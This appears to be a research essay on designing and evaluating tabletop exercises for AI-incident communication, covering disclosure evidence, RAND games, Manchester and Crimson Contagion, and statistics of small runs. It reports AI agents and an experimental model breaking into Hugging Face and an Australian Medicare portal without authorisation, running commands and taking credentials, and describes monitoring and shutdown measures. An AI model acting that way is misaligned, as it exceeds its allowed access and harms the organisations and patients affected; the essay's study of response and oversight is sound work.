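Early disclosure may not keep a story small. In *Stormy Weather* (2003), Arpan and Pompper report that when an organisation broke its own bad news, journalists found its spokespeople more credible but also became more interested in the story. An exercise in which the journalist thanks the company and asks nothing further would encourage executives to expect, perhaps wrongly, that disclosure will make the press lose interest.

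*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on admitting uncertainty. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including a field experiment on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a fact or figure alone, and others also saw how uncertain it was. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was put into words instead of a numerical range. The hospitals may therefore lose less trust by saying "between 1 and 20 of every 1,000 records" than by saying "an uncertain number of records".

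These studies support early disclosure and honest ranges, but their participants were only reading about a crisis or a statistic, not deciding whether to take a pill. Small losses of trust in a number about immigration might be larger for a number about the reader's own medicine, and credibility ratings don't show whether people would follow an instruction.

### Distrust in RAND's games

People may also already distrust the speaker. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China runs a coordinated information campaign that exploits American grievances about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, and the crisis escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again acted as the president's Principals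 Committee.

Players concluded that hostile messages succeeded because their targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. The country's existing diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might also be too slow to counter a campaign of such messages. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion apart in time to decide on a response. State and local officials might be the first to face the campaign, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the AI systems involved.

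The finding about distrust is a judgment by people playing senior officials. The scenario assumes that the grievances exist, but no participant plays the people who hold them. Officials may find it comforting to blame the audience when hostile messages work, because then they don't have to ask whether the complaints are justified. A worker who has lost a job to an AI system has a reason to be angry whether or not China amplifies it, and a statement that treats such workers as dupes would probably confirm their distrust.

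A facilitator could explore this with an inject in which a hostile account publishes a genuine document, such as the results of a safety test that an AI company failed and did not disclose. Officials who have prepared a warning about foreign disinformation then have to admit that the document is real. They could still say who released it, but if they call it fake and a journalist confirms the next day that it is genuine, few people will believe their later denials.

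There is some evidence outside the games that people distrust AI even before an incident. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a JWS Research survey from August 2026, taken before Australians learned that an AI agent had entered a Medicare website. In the survey, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity, and 28% were conflicted.

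*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports RAND's findings from the Business and Civil Society scenario and an Economic Crisis scenario. The players came from government, business, civil society and think tanks in the United States, Europe and Asia. Officials in the Societal Warfare games worried about the public distrusting AI companies, but in these games the players themselves distrusted the companies. They feared that AI companies would resist oversight and that a few companies could gather enough wealth to destabilise democratic government. The main takeaways cover both scenarios together, so it is hard to say how much of this worry arose in the Business and Civil Society games.

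If even invited experts don't trust a developer's account, a statement from the developer alone is unlikely to reassure the public. The independent evaluation that RAND recommends would let governments do more than repeat the company's account. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, a literature review and five tabletop exercises to identify what organisations outside government can do. One of its suggestions is for employers, unions, professional bodies and community organisations to provide credible information about AI's risks and benefits. In the hospital example, a pharmacists' association might be a better source of medicine advice than the company that made the tool. The association could also refuse to repeat the hospitals' message, so an exercise should have a real pharmacist play the association and be free to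 refuse.

### Hugging Face speaks before the developer knows

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

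For those four days, the public knew about the attack but OpenAI didn't know that it had caused it, so no communications policy could have made it confess on 16 July. OpenAI could have had a quick way to find out whether its agents were involved, and an honest answer to give while it investigated.

The inject for this failure is a call from a journalist, who asks the developer whether its agents were behind an intrusion that another company has just announced. Nobody in the room knows, because nobody has checked. A press officer might reply that the company has no evidence of involvement, which is true but misleading, since it suggests that somebody has looked. The group could instead say that it is examining its training and test systems and will report by a stated hour. Then it has to work out who can list every agent that was running that week and every outside computer the agents contacted.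 If no one can, the company can't keep its promise to the journalist.

Since the attack, OpenAI has changed its monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a system that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI claims that under this system its security staff would have received an alert more than a day before the July break-in. That is the company's own judgment, made after it had studied the attack, and an alert only helps if the person who receives it understands it. An exercise could add a second deadline for telephoning the possible target, which would want to check its own systems even if the responders paused the agents in time.

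Hugging Face's disclosure also helped organisations that had never contacted it. After the attack, OpenAI began searching its earlier training and evaluation for other organisations its models had affected, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). In mid-August, the search turned up four Australian public bodies, including the agency that runs Medicare.

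### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, or 19 June in Australia, an experimental OpenAI model entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI had given the model a research question about government spending on skin medicines. According to IT-Online, the model gained non-public access, ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics.

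Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the government's side from documents tabled on 23 November. Together with the other reports, it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal, and neither OpenAI nor the agency notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has a record of the incident |
| Early September | Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice |
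| 10 September | OpenAI emails a publicly listed address at Services Australia |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email |
| Around 20 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, after nine days |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

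For up to 55 of the 84 days between the intrusion and the email, OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion. For at least the last 29, it had a record and told nobody in the Australian government. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, but the second depended on what people decided to do with information they already had, and a tabletop exercise can rehearse those decisions.

Kwon gave two explanations at the hearing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the organisations affected, according to Kwon. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff saw the matter as a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies.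 A deadline for the first notice would help people who are waiting for facts. People who think a breach of a government website concerns only engineers need a list of who else to call.

Waiting for all the facts could have taken much longer than a month. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and Information Age reports that the review covers around 50 petabytes of data. The company told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. If a company finishes a review of that size before notifying anyone, the organisations it identifies early have to wait until the end of the review to be told.

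The government was also slow. Information Age found in the tabled documents that the email took nine days to get from an agency inbox to the prime minister's office, and that some staff feared OpenAI would announce the breach before the government did. Nobody seems to have decided beforehand whether the two would speak jointly or separately. The government spoke first. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), appeared five days later, too late for the company to claim credit for telling the public.

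The late start also left journalists to describe the data differently. KBC called it "non-sensitive", while *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) described a portal containing private information. A list of the types of file opened, published on the first day, would have given reporters more exact information.

An exercise could have rehearsed this failure with a single inject, a log entry showing that a model opened non-public files on a foreign government's health website eight weeks ago. The security team can't yet tell whether the files include patients' records, and the chief executive is due to meet that country's deputy prime minister in three weeks. The group has to decide who calls whom before the end of the day. If it decides to wait, the facilitator moves the story forward to the evening before the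 meeting and asks what the chief executive should say. The public accounts don't show whether Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles, but an exercise can make sure the question comes up.

The organisers could give the government a matching inject, in which an email about a "model incident" arrives in a general inbox on a Thursday from a sender nobody recognises. Participants trace the email from desk to desk, and each explains what would make them pass it on. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's message, so the agency might have had no other warning.

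OpenAI has since promised to notify organisations even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. Kwon said the company alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is one case, reported by the company itself, in a month when OpenAI was under close scrutiny in Australia.

Australian law on reporting AI incidents is less settled than some headlines suggest. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The main one on disclosure, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start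 date. HeadTopics adds that Albanese expected national AI standards, due by the end of the year, to prescribe how companies notify, and that companies which report in time would probably get some protection from penalties. Such protection would weaken the lawyers' case for silence, but an exercise held now can't use the Australian deadline because none has been announced. Organisers could run the log-entry inject with limits of 24 and 72 hours and compare what the first reports contain.

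### A statement for the hospitals' third hour

The hospital managers have no press team, and the people at risk are their own patients. Suppose they switch off the records tool at 11:00 and want to publish a statement by 11:30. They know about two wrong doses, both entered on Sunday, so they suspect the errors began at the weekend.

Before publishing, the group marks every sentence as known, suspected or unknown. An instruction or a promise gets the mark of the least certain fact it relies on.

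| Sentence in the draft | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool that copies information into our patients' records has been making errors, including wrong doses of medicine. | Known | The pharmacist found them and the developer confirmed the fault |
| We switched the tool off at 11:00 today. | Known | The managers gave the order |
| About 400 urgent referrals a day will be late while it is off. | Suspected | Staff estimate |
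| We think that the tool made errors in between 1 and 20 of every 1,000 records. | Suspected | Developer's estimate |
| We think that the errors began this weekend. | Suspected | Both wrong doses were entered on Sunday |
| We do not know whether the errors have harmed anyone. | Unknown | Nobody has reviewed the patients' treatment |
| If we have changed your dose since Saturday, compare the label with your letter, and phone us before your next dose if they differ. | Suspected | Depends on when the errors began |
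| We will publish an update by 17:00, even if we have learned nothing new. | Known | A named manager has the task |

The marks are for the group, but readers should be able to infer them from the wording. "We think" and "we do not know" are usually enough. The writer also has to distinguish between finding no evidence that something happened and finding evidence that it did not. IT-Online's report of OpenAI's apology first says that individual patient records at Services Australia "were not accessed", and later that the review to date had found no evidence of access to medical records. The later statement is weaker because it would remain true even if somebody found such evidence the next day.

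A pharmacist should approve the instruction about doses, because a patient who misses an essential medicine while waiting on the phone could be worse off than one who takes a slightly wrong dose. The managers also need enough people to answer the calls, since the warning will do little good if thousands of patients call and can't get through.

On Tuesday at 9:00, the developer reports that the errors began with an update three weeks earlier, on 25 October. This contradicts the sentence about the weekend. It also means that Monday's instruction covered roughly a tenth of the records at risk, since the tool handled about 60,000 records over the weekend and 630,000 over the three weeks. A patient whose dose changed on 3 November would have read that instruction and concluded that she was safe.

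Adding "we think" made the sentence about the weekend honest, but it didn't protect her. Two errors on one Sunday were weak evidence of when the problem started, so the group should have marked the start date as unknown. Even a reasonable suspicion would have been a poor basis for the instruction, because comparing a label with a letter takes a minute and a wrong dose can kill. Managers can give their best guess when they explain what happened, but they should base the instruction on the worst case they can't rule out.

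The revised statement begins with the correction:

> Yesterday we said we thought the errors began this weekend. That was wrong, and our advice left out many patients. The developer has traced the errors to an update on 25 October. We are checking whether any occurred earlier. If we have changed your dose since 1 October, compare the label with your letter, and phone us before your next dose if they differ. We think between about 600 and 13,000 records contain errors. We still do not know whether anyone has been harmed.

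The group marks the correction as known, since the managers can check it against what they published. It is also known that the developer traced the fault, but the start date is only suspected until the hospitals have tested it. The managers know that they are checking older records. The instruction now depends on how far back the errors go, which is unknown, so it includes a margin of more than three weeks. The number of records is suspected, because the estimate is based on a constant error rate, and the harm is still unknown.

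Testing the start date takes more work than participants may expect. If clerks check 300 records from before the update and find no errors, they can rule out an earlier error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The developer's range goes down to 0.1%, and to rule out a rate that low they would need to check about 3,000 records and find no errors. A facilitator can wait until someone proposes removing the margin after the 300 clean records, then give the group the 3,000-record figure.

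The developer may press for different wording, such as "a small number of records". The managers could reply that 13,000 isn't small, and that even 600 isn't small to the people affected. If the two organisations can't agree by the deadline, the hospitals should publish alone, because the people affected are their patients.

The facilitator can test either version by giving it to someone who took no part in the exercise, telling her that she is a patient whose dose changed on 3 November, and asking what she would do next. Monday's draft fails this test, although it contains no lie.

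### Warning people and defending a company

A press officer might want to add that the tool has safely processed millions of records and that the developer takes safety very seriously. Both claims may be true, but patients can't act on them, and they push the instruction further down the page. A group that prepares a warning and a defense of the developer's reputation at the same time will probably spend more time on the defense, because its members' jobs depend on that reputation.

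The warning is worth rehearsing because other people's safety depends on it and it becomes less useful with every hour of delay. Only the hospitals know which patients had a change of dose. Translations, staff for the telephones, and a way to reach people who don't read news websites have to be arranged in advance. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise left open what to ask of civilians, which they couldn't have done if they'd had to write the actual instruction.

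Rehearsing the defence is also reasonable. If patients hear a rumour that an AI system has deleted everyone's records, some may stay away from a hospital that could treat them safely. A company may lose customers for a product that works if people wrongly blame it, and it will struggle to warn the public next time if nobody believes it. Executives will have to answer hostile questions in public anyway. At the Sydney hearing, Kwon apologised, committed OpenAI to immediate notification and regular updates, and said it would support a framework for mandatory disclosure. Those commitments may help the company's image, but legislators can also hold the company to them.

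The risk is that executives will rehearse only how to defend their companies. Axios, relying mostly on unnamed sources, described AI companies preparing for a political revolt after a catastrophe, which suggests that their attention is on the backlash. Practising hard questions may teach executives to answer them clearly or to avoid them.

Organisers can separate warning the public from defending the company by holding a session for each, with the warning first. Doctors, engineers and a patient representative write the warning, and lawyers may correct facts but not delay publication. The organisers then measure how many minutes passed before a person at risk had an instruction they could follow, and how many sentences later proved wrong. In the other session, executives answer questions from a critic who plays the chair of a parliamentary committee and has the published warning and the full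 logs. They may defend the company as strongly as they like, as long as the critic finds nothing in the logs that contradicts their answers.

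## Whether exercises improve real responses

A group that writes a clear warning in 20 minutes during an exercise may take all day in a real emergency. To find out whether exercises improve real responses, researchers have to follow participants afterwards, and few have done so. AI exercises are so new that the best evidence comes from medicine, public health and cybersecurity, where organisations have rehearsed emergencies for much longer.

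Participants' confidence is the easiest outcome to measure. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports on tabletop exercises in four countries. In two of them, the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed afterwards that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but people who have spent time on an exercise would like to think it was useful.

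*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of exercises about disasters with many casualties. Most of the studies measured several things.

| What the researchers measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Reaction, such as whether participants found the exercise useful | 10 |
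| Learning, such as scores on a knowledge test | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise, such as sorting patients correctly | 8 |
| Behaviour at work afterwards | 2 |
| Results for an organisation or a real response | 3 |

Only three studies account for the last two rows. One followed hospitals' preparedness for two years, and another reported that participants had taken on preparedness jobs and kept improving their contingency plans. Only the third concerned a real disaster, the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, and the scenario Prashanth and colleagues list for it matches a live exercise, not a tabletop one. Evidence about memory is also limited. One study retested participants' knowledge a week later.

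Other reviews found similar weaknesses. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 studies, most of which relied on feedback from participants or reflections from organisers. Only two gave adequate information on every point of a standard quality checklist. In cybersecurity, *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) screened 140 papers and reviewed 14. Six of the 14 discussed whether the exercise had worked, but none of the six reported using a specific research method to find out. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* adds that nobody knows whether the usual ways of assessing exercises are effective.

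Researchers have seldom studied exercises in a way that could reveal failure, so none of this shows that exercises fail. Some reports from real emergencies are encouraging. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries that had held regional exercises together said these had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. But the same paper found that participants rated their exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. This is a concern for AI exercises, because most are held mainly to find gaps.

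### Manchester, two months later

The 2017 Manchester Arena bombing gave researchers an unusual opportunity to study whether exercises help, because many of the staff who treated the victims had recently rehearsed for a similar attack. On 22 March, 108 health staff, mostly commanders, took part in Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise on a new plan for distributing casualties between hospitals. A week later, in the live Exercise Socrates, ambulance crews and hospitals used the plan in real time with 187 simulated casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

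Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had attended an exercise were more confident in their training, rating it 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 among the others. This was the only clear difference among 18 comparisons. Staff who had attended an exercise rated their own response to the attack 4.06 on average and the others rated theirs 3.94, a gap that chance could easily produce.

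The exercises may still have helped. Staff who had missed them worked beside colleagues who had attended, and some attendees said the others were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If knowledge spreads this way, comparing the two groups will underestimate the benefit.

The interviews contain more specific evidence. One responder had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries and said this changed which patients went to surgery that night. A hospital had fixed simple problems with its blood supply after the exercise. Managers chose to use the new distribution plan while it was still in development because Socrates had given them confidence in it. These accounts rely on memory, and several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, a government agency that had helped with the exercises. The paper's description of its findings as "strong objective evidence"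 seems too generous, but a changed decision about surgery is still much better evidence than a feeling of being prepared.

Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, the live exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. The people who went to each exercise had different jobs, which could explain some of this difference. The gap was smaller among the eight who attended both, of whom five credited Socrates and three credited Elsa, but eight people are too few to settle the matter.

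An AI company may not get the same benefit. The Manchester staff had rehearsed a specific plan, and within two months they faced almost exactly the event it covered. Participants in an exploratory AI exercise usually have no plan to rehearse, and the incident they eventually face may be quite different from the one in the exercise.

### What predicts success in a cybersecurity exercise

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 learners, most of them students, in 23 teams. The teams played an organisation's incident response staff over five exercises of about 90 minutes each. They investigated suspicious connections, advised users and wrote reports, with up to 18 tasks to complete. Software recorded their actions and the emails they sent to fictional colleagues.

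The researchers classified each task and email using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research that ranks mental work from remembering a fact to creating something new. They then compared the level each task required with the highest level in the team's emails about it, scoring the mismatch as 0 if the levels were the same, 1 if they were neighbouring and 2 if they were further apart. Each point of mismatch reduced the odds of completing the task by about 35%. If a well-matched team had a 70% chance of success, a one-point mismatch would lower it to about 60%.

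Once the researchers accounted for mismatch, the level of the emails no longer predicted success. A sophisticated discussion apparently doesn't help much when the task calls for a simple instruction. However, the factors in the statistical model, including mismatch, explained only about 4% of the variation in results. A different model, which used the wording of the emails and the record of the teams' actions, predicted results better. Given one completed and one uncompleted task, it would assign the completed one a higher chance of success about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

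Some of the link between mismatch and failure may come from the scoring. If a team sent no email about a task, the researchers gave it the maximum mismatch, so a team that never attempted a task would count as both badly matched and unsuccessful. The study is also correlational, and "success" means completing tasks in the same exercise. It didn't measure performance in a later exercise or a real incident. Its methods could help organisers see where a group is struggling, but it doesn't show that practice improves performance.

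Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) concerns real events. The insurance broker compared companies' descriptions of their own security with their insurance claims and found that those that regularly held tabletop exercises and drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. If the risk were otherwise 10% a year, that would make it 8.7%. But companies that rehearse probably also take more care over passwords and updates. Marsh suggests that planning encourages better security habits, which is plausible, but careful companies may simply do both. Marsh also counted whether a damaging event happened at all, whereas exercises mainly prepare people for what to do after a break-in.

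### Two warnings before COVID-19

An exercise can find a real problem without leading to any change. From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise, in which agencies practise how they would actually coordinate. It followed two tabletop exercises earlier that year. In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu spreads around the world. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part.

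According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department was supposed to lead the federal response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. It lacked the money for a severe pandemic, and the country couldn't make enough masks, needles or vaccines. States were unsure how to request supplies, and closing schools at different times caused confusion. The report is dated January 2020, and American hospitals were short of masks within about three months.

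HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration had taken little action on many of the lessons. The five months between the exercise and the pandemic were too short to build a mask industry, but they should have been enough to decide which department could give orders to the others. HHS also restricted the report to people who needed to know, and released it publicly only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

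Britain held a national exercise on pandemic flu more than three years before the Covid-19 pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes the exercise, which ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 with over 950 participants. Peters's *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* quotes the report's conclusion that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020) quotes a more specific warning: hospitals planned to free up beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support them. In spring 2020 hospitals moved thousands of patients into care homes, many of which were already struggling with sickness among residents and staff.

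The government disputes that it ignored the exercise. In *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus*, the Department of Health and Social Care claims that it accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on every one "have been taken forward". At least one had a concrete result. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2020), officials had drafted a flu bill that they could quickly turn into the Coronavirus Act 2020. But "taken forward" can describe anything from a finished reform to an item on an agenda, so outsiders can't tell from the claim whether social care was any better prepared.

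The people who could have acted on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus may not have known about them. Local councils arrange much of England's social care, and according to Peters, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the lessons had been kept from councils. In a submission among the Inquiry's documents (DHSC, 2023), officials asked for agreement to publish the lessons and acknowledged that government bodies had so far declined every request for the report.

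According to the ministerial statement, the designers of Cygnus didn't intend it to cover other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. Participants practised coping with mass illness, so even if the government had fixed every fault they found, it would not have had a tested plan for keeping people apart.

These cases are famous because a disaster followed. Newspapers don't cover exercises that predicted shortages in crises that never came, so the famous cases can't show how often exercises are right. They do show that a correct finding needs someone responsible for it, money and an audience, none of which an exercise provides by itself.

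### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also lose a finding by changing the exercise. In 2002, the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a war exercise that cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that American forces couldn't intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 American warships, including an aircraft carrier.

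The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They also restricted Van Riper's next moves. For example, he had to leave some of his air defences exposed and could not attack aircraft bringing in American troops. He gave up his command during the exercise and complained publicly that the organisers had scripted the result.

Restarting was defensible because thousands of troops were waiting to try other methods. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the military would learn more from another 13 days of experiments than from stopping on the first day. The restrictions damaged the evidence more than the restart did, because beating an opponent who is barred from using the moves most likely to succeed shows little about the winner's methods.

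Something similar could happen in an AI exercise if executives withdraw their model in the first ten minutes and leave the facilitator with 100 minutes to fill. The facilitator may reasonably ask them to continue as though a court had ordered the model back into service. The after-action report should still record how quickly they withdrew it and that the facilitator overruled them. Otherwise readers may think the company kept a dangerous model running for two hours.

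### Objections to AI exercises

Sceptics can argue that AI scenario writers put their own beliefs into the story and then treat participants' alarm as evidence for them. A writer who scripts agents taking over factories has already assumed that agents can do so. The problem also occurs outside AI. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, drew lessons from 25 exercises with 743 trainees and found that designers who relied on intuition tended to choose topics that interested them over topics that addressed gaps in trainees' knowledge.

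An exercise can be useful even if its premise is false, provided nobody cites the exercise as evidence for the premise. If officials discover that they don't know who is allowed to disconnect a data centre, they have found a gap that would also matter in an ordinary cyberattack. Organisers could check how much the findings depend on their own beliefs by asking a sceptic to write a milder version of the scenario and running both. Findings that appear in both versions don't depend on the disputed premise.

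Many players in RAND's exercises and in Intelligence Rising probably cared about AI risk already, so their preferences don't represent other people's. But selecting such players makes evidence of ignorance more convincing. If 12 specialists in AI policy don't know whom to call at a laboratory, a less specialised group is unlikely to do better.

Nobody in an exercise loses a job, an election or a relative, so an exercise can't reliably show whether people would be willing to do something costly, such as suspend a profitable model. The lack of real consequences matters much less when testing whether they are able to do it, because a telephone number that doesn't work in an exercise won't work in a real crisis either. The Manchester interviews also suggest that people can carry a practised decision over into an event with terrible stakes.

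The last objection is that participants who are asked what they lacked will request new capabilities, as RAND's participants did, and will not suggest closing their own departments. Organisers that do policy research or sell training may also welcome a long list of requests.

But participants who would benefit from a request can still be right to make it. In the Crimson Contagion report, HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion in new funding as soon as a dangerous flu strain appeared. HHS was asking for a bigger budget for itself, but supplies did run short a few months later. The sensible response is to make participants choose among their requests. Facilitators could set the number of points each proposal requires, give participants 100 points to divide among them, and require that some of those points come from an existing programme. A capability that participants choose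 under these limits deserves more attention than one they merely said they would like.

### What a few runs can prove

In all four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown. Four runs are too few to show that almost any such group would raise this doubt. If only 47% of groups would raise it, the chance of four in a row doing so would be about 5% (0.47⁴). The result therefore rules out rates below 47% at one-sided 95% confidence, but it is compatible with about half of all groups not raising the doubt.

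If an outcome occurs in all *n* runs, the lowest plausible rate by this standard is 0.05 to the power of 1/*n*. This lower bound is 74% for 10 runs and 89% for 26, the number of games in some of RAND's syntheses. It takes 59 runs to reach 95%.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the groups are independent and represent the people we want to study. RAND's groups shared scripts, facilitators and a network of invitations, and one set of 26 games used only five scenarios. If games with the same scenario always agreed, there would be only five independent observations, and the bound would fall from 89% to 55%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. The formula also doesn't correct for unrepresentative groups, so even a thousand runs with AI policy specialists would be evidence only about such specialists.

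Problems can also go unnoticed when an exercise is run only a few times. If 30% of groups would notice a particular problem, there is a 24% chance that none of four groups will. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised telecommunications, and the report might have omitted this if the guests had been slightly different.

The point was still valid even though three groups missed it. An organisation needs only one group to notice a fault, and can then check it directly. It needs many runs to support a claim about how decision-makers usually behave.

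### Scenarios and the incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of its experimental models entered an Australian Medicare website. These incidents allow a rough comparison with earlier exercises.

| What happened | Closest exercise or scenario | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents before anyone had traced it to OpenAI | Robot Insurgency, where nobody knows who is behind the agents | A developer that doesn't know its own agents are responsible |
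| OpenAI had a record of the Medicare intrusion for at least 29 days before it told the agency | FlowGPT, where ministers depend on the developer's account | A developer that gives no account, so ministers don't know they need one |
| OpenAI's warning went to a public email address and took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office | Wasil and colleagues' scenario, where worried employees don't know whom in government to call | A government that receives the warning and passes it on slowly |
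| A search of past training and tests turned up more affected organisations | The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, where a laboratory may have lost control of a system | Many small intrusions and no visible crisis |

The scenarios were right about several important difficulties: people couldn't tell who was responsible, governments depended on a company for the facts, and messages moved slowly between organisations. But they overstated the scale. The hard questions in the Medicare case were whether a strange log entry justified a phone call and whom to call, and nobody had to choose between mobilising against China and shutting down the power supply.

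The scenarios also started too late. Most opened with a briefing to senior officials who had already gathered because something terrible had happened. In the Medicare case, the Australian government had no reason to meet until OpenAI's email arrived. An exercise could start earlier by hiding the first sign of trouble among 50 routine alerts and sending them to the staff who would normally read them. The senior participants would join only if someone decided to call them.

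This comparison benefits from hindsight. With dozens of published scenarios, anyone can find one that resembles a given incident, and another writer might choose different features to compare. A fairer test would use predictions made before the event. Organisers could publish a list of the five decisions they expect to be hardest in the next real incident, then check it against the first detailed account of that incident.

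The incidents also don't show whether exercises help. OpenAI has said that it holds preparedness exercises, but the public accounts don't reveal whether the staff who handled the Medicare record had ever attended one. The delay is evidence about exercises only if they had, in which case the exercise didn't prevent it.

### A test that could fail

A better test would start with one question, such as whether having a named contact helps a company warn an affected organisation sooner. Participants would play an AI company's incident staff and receive the log-entry inject based on the Medicare case. In half of the runs, the company's records would include the name and telephone number of the affected agency's security officer, and in the other half only a public email address. The organisers would assign groups to the two versions by lot and keep everything else the same.

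Keeping everything else the same is difficult when people deliver the injects. One of the studies that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed in 2024 found that facilitators did things they shouldn't have and left out things they should have done. Software can reduce the problem. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues used for their 25 exercises stores each scenario in a file, so organisers can repeat it under consistent conditions. It can also run up to 100 teams at once.

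The number of runs needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. If 80% of groups with a named contact phoned the agency within the hour and only 20% of the others did, about 13 runs of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 80% and 50%, the organisers would need about 45 runs of each version. With 13 people in each run, that is nearly 1,200 participants, too many to recruit from former cabinet secretaries but possible with company staff in small teams. Four runs of each version would be enough to detect only an overwhelming effect.

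The organisers also have to decide what counts as a good response before anyone plays. Hurley, writing for the technology news site IT Brew, reports that CYGNVS, a company that sells an incident response platform, recommends setting the success criteria in advance. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told him that without a clear plan people end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". For the log entry, four yes-or-no criteria might be enough:

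- Within 30 minutes, the group names the person who will contact the agency.
- The first message identifies the website and the types of file the model opened.
- The message states nothing as fact that the log doesn't support.
- The group decides who will tell the agency's government, and by when.

Two people who don't know which version a group played should score its decisions separately. The organisers can first remove references to the contact from the transcripts. If the scorers often disagree, the criteria are too vague, and it is better to discover this in a trial run than after 90 exercises.

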